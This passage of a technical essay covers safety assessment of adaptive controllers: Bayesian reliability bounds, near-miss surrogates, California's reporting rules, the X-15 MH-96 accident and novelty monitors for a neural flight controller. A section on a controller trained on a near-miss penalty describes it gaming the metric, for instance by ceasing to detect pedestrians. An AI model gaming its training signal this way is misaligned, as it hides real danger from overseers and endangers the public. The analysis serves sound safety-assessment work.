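If the assessor has weaker prior knowledge and can set a lower bound only on the total failure rate, not on the rate of each failure type, the monitor can never recover from a false alarm. In that case, a good monitor might be one that never gives false alarms. A single false alarm rules out that possibility, and no number of later successes can restore it.

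The coarse analysis is too optimistic, even with the worst available prior, because its data don't record whether a failure was a false alarm or a miss. For any prior, confidence after an untyped failure is a weighted average of the confidence after a false alarm and the confidence after a miss. If a prior implies that good monitors fail mostly by missing, confidence falls sharply after a false alarm but only slightly after a miss, so averaging the two hides most of the sharp fall.

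When a log doesn't record failure types, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. This is safe whatever the types were, but it can be stricter than necessary. In the example above, recording that there was one failure of each type would cut the number of further successes required by more than half.

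All these figures are worst cases. An assessor with evidence that good monitors make both kinds of error about equally often would lose much less confidence after one false alarm. Without such evidence, a single label can greatly change the assessor's confidence, and the label for a false alarm comes from a simulation of what a cyclist might have done.

### When outcomes come in runs

The calculations above treat every decision as independent, but ten decisions in one second about the same cyclist are not really ten separate tests. The van's stops are not independent either, because it carries $\hat b$ from one stop to the next. If it brakes too weakly at the first wet junction, it will probably do so at the second.

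Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence without rejecting it. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is immediately followed by another. If $\lambda = x$, outcomes are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger than $x$, failures and successes both come in clusters. If $\lambda = 1$, every outcome repeats the first, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length.

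A calculation with Salako and Zhao's (2022) method shows an odd consequence of this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes an assessor who is 75% confident that a protection system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who needs confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000. Suppose this assessor also sees a 5% chance that outcomes cluster.

| Demands without a failure | Worst-case confidence in the bound |
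|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 35,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 500,000 | 9% |

Demands handled without a failure raise confidence in a system at first, because an unreliable system with independent outcomes would probably have failed. But after 500,000 such demands, even a good system that fails once in 100,000 would almost certainly have failed too. The remaining explanation is that the outcomes are not independent, so the long run of successes is weak evidence about the failure rate. The conditions may have been unusually easy, or whoever checked the outcomes may have missed the failures. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to rule out such problems before relying on a long failure-free record.

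Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the software might have no faults, since a perfect system would also produce an endless clean record. With 70% prior confidence in perfection and the same 5% doubt, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. Few assessors could claim perfection for software built on machine learning.

The log has to record the order of outcomes as well as the totals. A record with a few scattered failures can eventually support more confidence than a spotless one, because a success after a failure is evidence that the system's outcomes are not stuck. Consecutive failures lower confidence and require much more operation to offset.

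Salako and Muhammad apply a similar check to the safety monitor. They use a Markov chain with three states (correct decision, false alarm and miss), in which the probability of each outcome depends on the one before. If the assessor has any doubt that outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero as a clean record grows. The result stays close to that of the simple model, which assumes independence, for longer when the doubt is smaller and prior confidence in the target is stronger. An assessor can run both models and rely on the simple one only where they agree.

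### Popov's criticism

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to describing a vehicle by a single accident rate per mile, because a motorway in light traffic and a city street in the rain carry very different risks. He divides driving into operating conditions, each with its own accident rate and share of the miles. Both quantities are uncertain, and he updates them from the log.

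In his main example, five vehicles drive 500 miles without an accident. The table gives the expected values before and after the drive, calculated from his priors.

| Operating condition | Share of driving, before and after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 22.8% | 6.6, 4.7 |
| 2 | 10%, 22.2% | 2.5, 2.2 |
| 3 | 40%, 24.8% | 1.3, 1.2 |
| 4 | 30%, 17.7% | 2.0, 1.9 |
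| 5 | 10%, 12.5% | 2.5, 2.1 |
| All driving | | 2.3, 2.5 |

The expected rate falls in every condition but rises overall, because the vehicles drove in the most dangerous condition far more often than expected. Pooling all the miles would hide this and show an improvement. With the mix of driving first expected, the overall rate would have fallen to about 2.0.

The rise therefore depends on treating the 500 miles as a guide to future driving. Popov gives his initial estimate of the mix a weight of only 100 miles, so the log soon outweighs it. This makes sense if customers chose the routes, but not if test engineers deliberately sent the vehicles to difficult places, so the log has to record who chose the routes and why.

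Popov then compares his method with CBI. His prior gives a 41% chance that the vehicles have at most two accidents per 1,000 miles. After the 500 clean miles, his method lowers this chance to 36%, while he reports that CBI raises it to 54%. He overstates the gap by placing the whole 41% at one accident per 1,000 miles, a better rate than the prior supports. If he had placed it at two per 1,000, CBI's figure would have stayed at 41%. That is still higher than 36%, which supports his point that CBI can be less cautious than a more detailed, ordinary Bayesian analysis.

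He also finds CBI far too harsh once accidents occur. With two accidents in the 500 miles, it gives 0.003% confidence in the same claim, compared with 34% for his method. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) called CBI too "brittle" for practical use.

Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI guarantees caution only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor gives it. They argue that if Popov had included the operating conditions in the CBI analysis, it would have been at least as cautious as his own. The false alarms and misses in their own study show the same effect, where pooling two kinds of failure hides unfavourable evidence, as pooling two kinds of road does. They defend the mathematics but concede the practical point, because an assessor with a pooled log cannot know how much caution has been lost. They do not answer the complaint about brittleness,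 and their own results tend to support it, since one false alarm can add thirty years to the driving required.

If an assessor keeps conditions separate by dividing a clean log into ten equal parts, the $3/n$ bound for each part is ten times weaker than the bound for the whole. Popov's method also treats the accident rates as unrelated, so a clean mile in the rain is no evidence about the rate on a dry road. He concedes that this is a strong assumption, since the same software fault could cause accidents in both conditions. Pooling, by contrast, counts every mile as full evidence about every condition. The rates are probably partly related, but Popov leaves open how an assessor could estimate the strength of that relationship.

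## Near misses and human takeovers as stand-ins for accidents

An assessor who divides a log by road and weather usually gets some parts with no collisions. Near misses are much more common, so engineers often count those instead. A frequent, mild event that stands in for a rare, serious one is called a surrogate measure.

A surrogate has to be frequent enough to count. It also has to be linked to the harm, so that a vehicle with more near misses has more collisions too, and this link has to stay the same across the controllers that the assessor compares. Suppose a vehicle has $N$ near misses per 10,000 km, counting collisions as the closest of them, and a share $q$ of these end in a collision. Then

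$$\text{collisions per 10,000 km} = N \times q$$

If the delivery van has 20 near misses per 10,000 km and one in 400 ends in a collision, it has 0.05 collisions per 10,000 km, or one every 200,000 km. An update then halves the near misses to 10, but one in 125 now ends in a collision. The collision rate has risen to 0.08 per 10,000 km, and an assessor who looked only at near misses would have approved the update. Near misses are easy to count, but the only direct way to measure $q$, the fraction that end in a collision, is to wait for collisions.

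### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. When the van is behind another vehicle, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{van}} - v_{\text{ahead}}}$$

A van 12 metres behind a lorry and closing at 8 m/s has a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. If the lorry is faster, the two are not on a collision course, so the measure is undefined. Time-to-collision changes from moment to moment, so analysts usually keep the lowest value from each encounter.

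Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving the patch of road where their paths cross and the other entering it. If a cyclist clears the crossing point 0.8 seconds before a van gets there, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Measuring it requires no assumption about what either would have done next, but the value is available only after the encounter is over. It can also miss a narrow escape. If the van stops 40 cm short of the cyclist's path and then waits ten seconds, the post-encroachment time is over ten seconds, although the lowest time-to-collision was very short.

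Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, reviewed 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. Simple time-to-collision suits vehicles in the same lane, and a two-dimensional form also covers crossing paths. Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. Neither time-to-collision nor post-encroachment time measures how severe a collision would be, so one second at walking pace counts the same as one second at 80 km/h.

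Both measures depend on accurate tracks of everyone involved. Salah and colleagues warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection benchmarks and still produce tracks too unstable for this purpose, for example when one road user hides another or the software confuses two of them. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a one-metre error in the gap shifts the time-to-collision by an eighth of a second. More seriously, a van's own log omits near misses with pedestrians the van never detected. Roadside laser scanners, which Salah and colleagues favour for continuous monitoring, could record these encounters independently, but only near the junctions that have them.

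### From near misses to a collision rate

Counting near misses isn't enough to tell what share of them end in a collision, but extreme value theory offers a way to estimate that share from how close they came. This branch of statistics deals with events beyond the range of the data, and hydrologists use it to estimate the height of floods that nobody has seen. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) applies an extreme value model to near misses along road corridors.

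The analyst picks a threshold, here a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds, and records how far below it each near miss went. An encounter that got down to 1.1 seconds has a depth of 0.4 seconds, and a collision has a depth of 1.5. Under fairly general conditions, depths beyond a strict enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto law:

$$P(\text{depth} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

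The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical depth. The shape $\xi$ sets how quickly very deep encounters become rare. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

With the van's 20 near misses per 10,000 km and a scale of 0.25 seconds, the collision rate per 10,000 km is 20 times the probability that a near miss reaches a depth of 1.5 seconds.

| Shape | Share of near misses below 1 second | Share that end in a collision | Collisions per 10,000 km | Distance per collision |
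|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11% | 0.01% | 0.002 | 4.8 million km |
| 0 | 14% | 0.25% | 0.05 | 200,000 km |
| +0.1 | 16% | 0.91% | 0.18 | 55,000 km |

The highest rate is about 87 times the lowest, yet the three laws look almost the same where there are data. Among 100 near misses, they predict 11, 14 and 16 encounters below one second, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the shape is about −0.17 or lower, the greatest possible depth is at most 1.5 seconds, and the model predicts that the van will never collide.

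With $n$ near misses and a true shape close to zero, the typical error in the estimated shape is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Estimating the shape to within 0.1 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 400 near misses. The van has to drive 200,000 km to collect them, and it would have one collision on average over that distance.

The 87-fold range somewhat overstates the problem, because it was calculated with the scale fixed at 0.25. The analyst estimates both parameters from the same data, and their errors partly cancel. With 400 near misses, the 95% interval for the collision rate then extends by a factor of roughly 3.7 in each direction. By the same approximation, counting collisions alone would take a little over twice the distance to reach that precision. The benefit of extrapolation depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about the shape. If the analyst knew that it was exactly zero,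 the advantage would be elevenfold.

Measurement noise can also raise the predicted rate. If unstable tracks spread out the recorded depths so that the scale appears to be 0.30 instead of 0.25, the rate at shape zero rises from 0.05 to 0.13. Choosing the threshold is difficult too, because it must exclude ordinary driving, which need not follow the extreme-value distribution, without leaving too few encounters to analyse. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) focuses on this choice.

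The law also has to hold down to zero seconds, and a vehicle's behaviour may change before that point. Suppose a safety monitor triggers emergency braking at one second. Encounters between 1.5 seconds and one second mostly reflect how the main controller drives, while the outcome of closer ones depends on the monitor. Since 86% of the near misses at shape zero never get below one second, the analyst would be predicting the monitor's failures mainly from encounters in which it never braked. A pedestrian the van never detects is even harder to include, because the van may hit that person at full speed without any of the milder encounters the method needs.

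### Comparing predictions with crashes

The natural way to check the three shapes is to drive further and count collisions. Over a million kilometres, they predict about 0.2, 5 and 18. A hundred vans could cover that distance by driving 10,000 km each, and the count would usually rule out at least one shape. By then the operator would also have a direct estimate of the collision rate, so the near misses would add less. The check is mainly useful if the same relationship between near misses and collisions holds for the next version of the software.

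Predictions made from near misses can be tested only for harms that are common enough to observe. A million kilometres of driving is enough to test a prediction about minor collisions, but not one about deaths, which are far rarer. To predict deaths from near misses, an analyst also has to estimate how often a collision kills someone, which depends on speed and on who is hit.

Some researchers predict crashes from near misses in simulated traffic, as in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026). A simulator can produce as many near misses as needed, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on whether simulated drivers make the same kinds of mistakes as real drivers, and as often. If they don't, even a million simulated encounters can yield a very precise estimate of the distribution's shape in the simulator that is wrong for real traffic.

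### What a takeover counts

Companies often test self-driving cars with a safety driver at the wheel. From 2014, California required them to report each year how often these drivers took over, and the reports became the best-known public figures on the technology. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the official term, "disengagement", covered a deactivation after a detected failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately.

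The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the software. Suppose the software gets into 100 doubtful situations in one month, two of which would end in a collision without a takeover. A nervous driver takes over in 60 of them and a relaxed driver in 20. The relaxed driver reports a third as many takeovers with the same software, and is also more likely to miss one of the two dangerous situations. Determining whether a particular takeover prevented a collision requires reconstructing the event.

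Route choice can change the count just as much. If software needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 on motorways, a company that splits 10,000 miles equally between the two will expect about 5.3 takeovers. If it drives 90% of those miles on motorways, it will expect about 1.5, a fall of 72% with the same software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles, that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

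Tracking a single company over time avoids some of these problems. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) analysed 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. They used reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in the disengagement rate as engineers fix faults. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so they placed the events at random within each month and repeated the analysis to see whether the placement affected the results.

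They ran a toolset with eight such models, and the predictions disagreed. Most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic compared with what happened next. The researchers then corrected each model using its own past errors, which brought the predictions much closer together. Their best estimate was that the car had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

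Zhao and colleagues recommend the method for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. Even if a model has made 500 correct forecasts, they were about earlier versions of the software. If the latest update makes the car much worse, the forecast stays the same until the next disengagement. When a controller changes every week, the trend always includes the least data about the version in use.

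They also say that treating disengagements per mile as an indicator of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, which makes them less able to take over when they need to. Takeovers then fall both because the software is better and because drivers fail to intervene when they should, and the total does not separate the two effects.

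Studies that Zhao and colleagues cite give this warning some support. In one, disengagements per mile fell as test cars accumulated miles over three years, but in another, crashes per mile seemed to stay constant over time. Anyone predicting crashes from disengagements would have expected the crash rate to fall too. However, this is not a controlled comparison, and crashes are rare enough that a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

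### California's change of metric

California dropped disengagement reports in the rules it adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed failures with voluntary and routine handovers. Companies had opposed any expansion of the reports and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety, and the department agreed.

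Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company must now report each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. It includes cases where the system's performance is degraded or inhibited. Each report gives the time, place and cause. Companies must report a failure even if their simulations predict that nothing would have happened.

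The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, but this duty applied only from 120 days later. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 26 August as the start of monthly reporting for test vehicles. Reports are quarterly for vehicles already on the market that still rely on a human to take over, and the first is due by 30 September.

The new count should depend less on how nervous the driver is, but it may leave out informative cases. Suppose the software misjudges the speed of a motorcycle and starts to pull out, and the driver stops the car. The old definition covered this because safety required the driver to act. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether the misjudgement was a malfunction. A learning controller may have learned the wrong thing even though every component worked as designed. If companies read "malfunction" narrowly, the reports will miss many of the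 errors that matter most for such controllers.

Test vehicles must also report hard braking. An event counts if the vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or higher. No driver has to judge whether an event counts. The report includes the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking began, so readers can calculate the time-to-collision. If the object was 20 metres away and the gap was closing at 10 m/s, the time-to-collision was two seconds.

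But the sample contains only encounters in which the vehicle braked hard, so it leaves out those in which the vehicle should have braked and didn't. The department also dropped a proposal to require companies applying for driverless testing to explain the causes of each braking event, because this would have taken too much work. The department can still ask about individual incidents.

Hard braking is both a sign of a hazard and a hazard itself. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately and other vehicles ran into them. They closed the investigation in August 2024, after a software recall.

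Companies have to include their counts of system failures and hard braking when they apply to test without a driver. This gives the department useful evidence, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the counts low. Zhao and colleagues had warned that disengagement figures could encourage companies to improve the figures instead of safety, and the new counts could do the same.

### A controller that learns from near misses

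A company might train its software directly on the surrogate. Suppose the van's controller receives a penalty whenever its time-to-collision falls below 1.5 seconds, and adjusts its driving to reduce those penalties. If it does this by keeping more distance and approaching junctions more slowly, collisions should fall too. However, it could also reduce the penalties in ways that leave collisions unchanged or make them more frequent.

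The easiest near misses to eliminate are often those just below the threshold. With a scale of 0.25 seconds and a shape of zero, 11 of the van's 20 near misses per 10,000 km have a time-to-collision between 1.3 and 1.5 seconds. The controller can move all of these above 1.5 seconds by lifting off the accelerator slightly earlier, which cuts near misses by 55%. The nine encounters below 1.3 seconds, which include all the collisions, don't change, so the van still has 0.05 collisions per 10,000 km.

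Extrapolation doesn't automatically solve this. An analyst who fits the same law to the remaining nine near misses, keeping the shape at zero, gets a scale of 0.45 and a predicted rate of 0.32 collisions per 10,000 km, more than six times the true rate. Lowering the threshold to 1.3 seconds gives the true rate here, but only because the training changed nothing below that point. With a real log, the analyst would have to find out where the training's effect stopped.

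The controller may also shift the danger to where the penalty does not apply. If the penalty counts only near misses with vehicles and people ahead, the controller can keep it low by braking hard at the slightest doubt, which gives the driver behind less time to react. Cruise's recall corrected miscalculations, not a badly chosen training target, but its cars' rear-end collisions illustrate a danger that a measure covering only the road ahead would miss. A controller that also learns what to treat as an obstacle can reduce its penalties by ceasing to detect some pedestrians, because near misses with them are then not recorded.

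In all these cases, the near-miss count was a reasonable surrogate for accidents until training made it a poor one. Data from the old controller cannot reveal the problem, because they were collected before training changed the link between near misses and accidents. The count can also become a poor surrogate without a trained penalty. Salah and colleagues describe a growing body of work that builds measures such as time-to-collision into controllers as constraints on their planned movements. For a vehicle with such a controller, a low near-miss count mainly shows that the constraint is working, at least for the objects that the vehicle detects.

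Engineers can keep some measures out of training and use them only for assessment. For the van, these could include the time-to-collision of vehicles behind it, or post-encroachment times from roadside sensors. But if managers choose each week's release by its score on these measures, they are also optimising for them, though more slowly than training would. After fifty releases, some of the improvement in scores may come from picking versions that happened to suit the measures. An assessor therefore needs to know how the company chose its releases as well as what it trained them on.

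### Near misses as early warnings

The best case for surrogates is that they can reveal danger before crashes do, which doesn't depend on predicting a collision rate. Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, such as crash records, which record harm after it has happened, from leading indicators, which change beforehand. Salah and colleagues point out that a crash must happen, be reported and have its location recorded before it can inform any decision. A junction where drivers misjudge gaps or cannot see people crossing can therefore stay dangerous for years before there are enough crashes to stand out.

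Suppose an update doubles the van's rates of near misses and collisions. Over the next 10,000 km, the operator would see about 40 near misses instead of 20, an increase that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods. The fleet would have to drive four million kilometres to see 40 collisions instead of 20. At 10,000 km a day, it would cover the first distance in one day and the second in more than a year, so an operator who tracks near misses could withdraw the update before anyone was hurt.

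Using near misses as an alarm requires knowing much less about how they relate to collisions. The operator needs to know only that a sudden rise in near misses makes a higher collision rate more likely, not whether one near miss in 400 or one in 4,000 ends in a collision. Mistakes also do less harm, because a false alarm takes time to investigate and may delay an update, whereas wrongly treating a fall in near misses as proof of safety may lead the operator to expand the fleet with a more dangerous controller.

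False alarms will be common if the operator compares raw totals. Near misses rise when customers order more deliveries in the city centre, so the comparison has to cover similar roads, traffic and weather. They can also rise because a new sensor detects cyclists that the old one missed, in which case the van may have become safer. An operator can check this by running the old and new perception software on the same recordings and comparing how many near misses each finds.

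## Signals from inside the controller

The controller's own variables can reveal a fault before it causes any near misses for an operator to count. On the delivery van's first wet stop, the controller's target deceleration was 3 m/s², but it measured only 2.4 m/s². The log records this 20% gap even if the road is empty and a near miss is impossible.

Controllers compute several such quantities as they run. The tracking error is the difference between the plant's target behavior and its actual behavior. A gain sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Changes in the learned parameters, such as the van's $\hat b$ or the weights of a neural network, show how much the controller is still learning. Engineers can also calculate how far the current inputs are from the controller's training data.

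These quantities are often a better measure of the controller's adaptation than of the danger. After twenty wet stops, the van has adapted to its brakes. Its gap is below 0.1 m/s² and $\hat b$ hardly moves, so both signals look much as they did in dry weather. But the brakes are still as weak as they were at the first wet stop, and neither signal shows whether they are good enough. If the system can supply at most 80 bar, the shortest possible stop from 72 km/h takes 31 metres on the wet road, compared with 25 on a dry one.

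### How the MH-96 set its gain

The best-documented internal signals from an adaptive controller come from the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet before gliding back to land, and the whole flight took about 12 minutes. At the top there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against, so the pilot steered with small rockets called reaction controls. On the way down the air thickened quickly, and tail movements that had done nothing a minute earlier turned the aircraft sharply.

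One of the three X-15s, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell adaptive control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. The system converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, using a simple model of how an ideal aircraft would respond. It subtracted the rate the gyroscopes measured, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

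A higher gain makes the aircraft follow the model more closely. But the actuators take time to respond, so above a critical gain, the corrections overshoot and the surfaces start to oscillate. The critical gain is higher in thin air, where the surfaces have less effect, than in dense air.

A conventional design would measure airspeed and pressure and look up a suitable gain. The MH-96 instead raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared. A filter picked out movement near the frequency at which the control loop naturally oscillates, and the system compared its amplitude $A$ with a fixed reference. In simplified form, the gain $K$ then changed according to

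$$\frac{dK}{dt} = c\,(A_{\text{ref}} - A)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If the oscillation was too small, the gain rose, and if it was too large, the gain fell. The system needed no air data, and it needed no test inputs either, because its own oscillation supplied the excitation.

The gain therefore indirectly measured how much effect the tail surfaces had, and the designers used it that way. A high gain meant that the air was thin and the pilot needed the rocket-powered reaction controls. According to Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), the MH-96 switched these controls on when the average gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%.

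This only works if nothing except an excessive gain produces movement at the filter's frequency, but Thompson and Welsh explain that almost any random vibration causes such movement too. Turbulence, electrical noise, structural flexing and the pilot's stick movements could all increase $A$ and so lower the gain even when it was not too high. A large, slow signal could cause the opposite error by driving the electronics to their limits and hiding the oscillation. The gain would then climb past its critical value until the control loop became unstable.

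### Sixty-four flights without a loss

The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. NASA counted only two persistent failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Technicians found eight other failed components during maintenance.

Adaptation helps explain why the pilots noticed so little. Each axis had two channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other compensated for the missing gain as far as it could. The aircraft then flew almost as well as before, so a fault could leave hardly any trace in how it handled. Other features of the system hid further cues. It cancelled the small changes in attitude that pilots expect when they lower the landing gear, and Thompson and Welsh write that such an aircraft feels "completely solid" until the pilot loses control. They attribute this to how the system interpreted stick movements, not to its variable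 gain.

The pilots thought the MH-96 was clearly better above the atmosphere and during re-entry than the fixed-gain systems in the other two aircraft, but about equal elsewhere. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable even after engineers had changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have flown it unaided.

The controller's gain, however, was seldom at the critical value. Thompson and Welsh call this "the rule rather than the exception", and add that only extreme deviations mattered. NASA describes one flight on which electrical noise reduced the gain so much that the pilot switched from the automatic reaction controls to the manual ones. On two flights, the gain was far too high, the actuators could not keep up with the commands, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

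Sixty-four flights without a loss show with 95% confidence only that the loss rate was below about 4.6% per flight, by the method behind the $3/n$ bound. At 12 minutes each, the flights total about 13 hours of free flight. NASA used a reliability model to estimate that the system would run for 200 hours between failures, and so few hours of flying could hardly have confirmed that estimate.

The X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight. NASA's count of failures covers that flight, but counting failed components does little to explain the breakup because, according to Thompson and Welsh, the MH-96 "functioned as designed".

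### The last flight

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs Major Michael Adams's flight of 15 November 1967, which was planned to reach 250,000 feet. A wingtip pod on the aircraft carried a probe that nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight before. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, and it disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

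The noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gain down, as an oscillation of the tail surfaces would have. The gain should have stayed near its maximum above the atmosphere, but it kept dropping below the 60% threshold, so the automatic reaction controls were off for most of the time that Adams needed them. No light or gauge warned him. Thompson and Welsh note that whenever he had a manoeuvre to fly, the rockets had by chance just come back on, and the aircraft responded.

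Shortly after the highest point, Adams switched to the manual reaction controls. He apparently misread his attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the nose further away from the direction of flight. The automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. At about 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways and went into a spin.

During the spin, the fast rotation and large stick commands hid the oscillation that normally lowered the gain, so all the gains rose to their maximum. A circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope made matters worse. It treated any yaw rate above 20 degrees a second as a sign of failure, and the aircraft really was turning that fast, so the circuit disconnected the yaw gyroscope.

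The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into denser air with its controller gain still far too high. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams could no longer control either. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

The gain showed signs of trouble almost three minutes before the spin. By itself, a low gain could have meant either noise or dense air, but a comparison with the altitude would have ruled out dense air. The aircraft's own altitude data were unreliable by then, but ground radar was still tracking the aircraft. The MH-96 could not make this comparison because its designers had deliberately made it independent of such data. Someone on the ground also reported that the tail actuators were moving more than usual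 and that Adams had a control problem, but the flight controller kept telling Adams that he was in good shape.

### What caused the accident

The original investigators concluded that technical problems had increased Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed to the accident, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. NASA later reopened the case. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only loss of a crew in aerospace flight on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

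Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that review, found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments. They trace the accident to the arcing probe, which managers had not required anyone to test in flight-like conditions, and to the ground team's failure to abort the mission. They also blame the MH-96, whose oscillation produced the forces that broke the aircraft. Disengaging the system would probably have prevented the oscillation, and Adams was supposed to do this when he switched to manual control, but they believe he forgot. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts more weight on how electrical, control and instrument failures combined to mislead the pilot.

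Thompson and Welsh had already divided the blame similarly. Faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation, so adaptation was not the only cause. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it should have worked despite such practical compromises. They also doubted that the aircraft had needed adaptive control, because the X-15s with fixed gains handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

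Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), blame the accident on the limits of 1950s adaptive control rather than on adaptation itself. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, assuming that the electrical disturbance had made one control surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, dived and spun much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller that accounts for actuator limits recovered from the same failure. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

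The simulation by Dydek and colleagues shows that the newer design can handle a failure that the older one can't. It is much weaker evidence about the accident, because it assumes the 80% loss. Thompson and Welsh's flight data show a different fault, in which noise lowered the gains and switched off the rockets. Dydek and colleagues also could not reproduce the recovery from the spin, and the fatal oscillation came after that recovery. A single simulated failure also can't support a claim about nearly 200 flights.

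The accounts based on flight data explain more. A fixed-gain system would not have prevented the arcing or the misread display, but its gain would not have risen to the maximum during the spin.

### Monitors for a neural flight controller

Decades later, NASA developed an experimental F-15 controller that could adapt to damage in flight. A neural network trained beforehand supplied the expected values of the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how forces on the aircraft change with its motion and control surfaces. Another program estimated the actual values during flight. A second neural network learned the differences between the expected and actual values so that the controller could compensate for a jammed or missing control surface.

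Researchers at West Virginia University built monitors for the network that learned in flight. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems* (2004), began with a novelty detector, a program that flags data unlike anything in a reference set. Their method, support vector data description, looks for the smallest sphere that contains the normal data. With centre $c$ and radius $R$, it solves

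$$\min_{c,\,R}\; R^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_i - c\|^2 \le R^2 \text{ for every normal point } x_i$$

A new point outside the sphere counts as novel.

A plain sphere is usually too crude. Suppose an engineer plots the van's dry stops by brake pressure and deceleration. They lie close to a straight line, and a circle around the whole line would also take in a wet stop at 30 bar and 2.4 m/s², although that combination never occurs on a dry road. The method therefore replaces ordinary distance with one based on a similarity score,

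$$K(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/s^2}$$

which lets the boundary bend to follow the data. A small $s$ makes the boundary fit tightly and raises more false alarms, while a large $s$ lets more unusual points through. Engineers also have to choose how far outside the boundary a point may lie before it triggers an alarm, and Liu and colleagues say that this takes sufficient testing in each application.

They drew the boundary around 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight in a simulator. They then simulated two failures: a left stabilator (a movable tailplane) stuck at three degrees and a right aileron with half its surface missing. Each run lasted about ten seconds, with the failure halfway through. The novelty score rose after both failures, and rose more after the aileron damage, which was the more serious failure.

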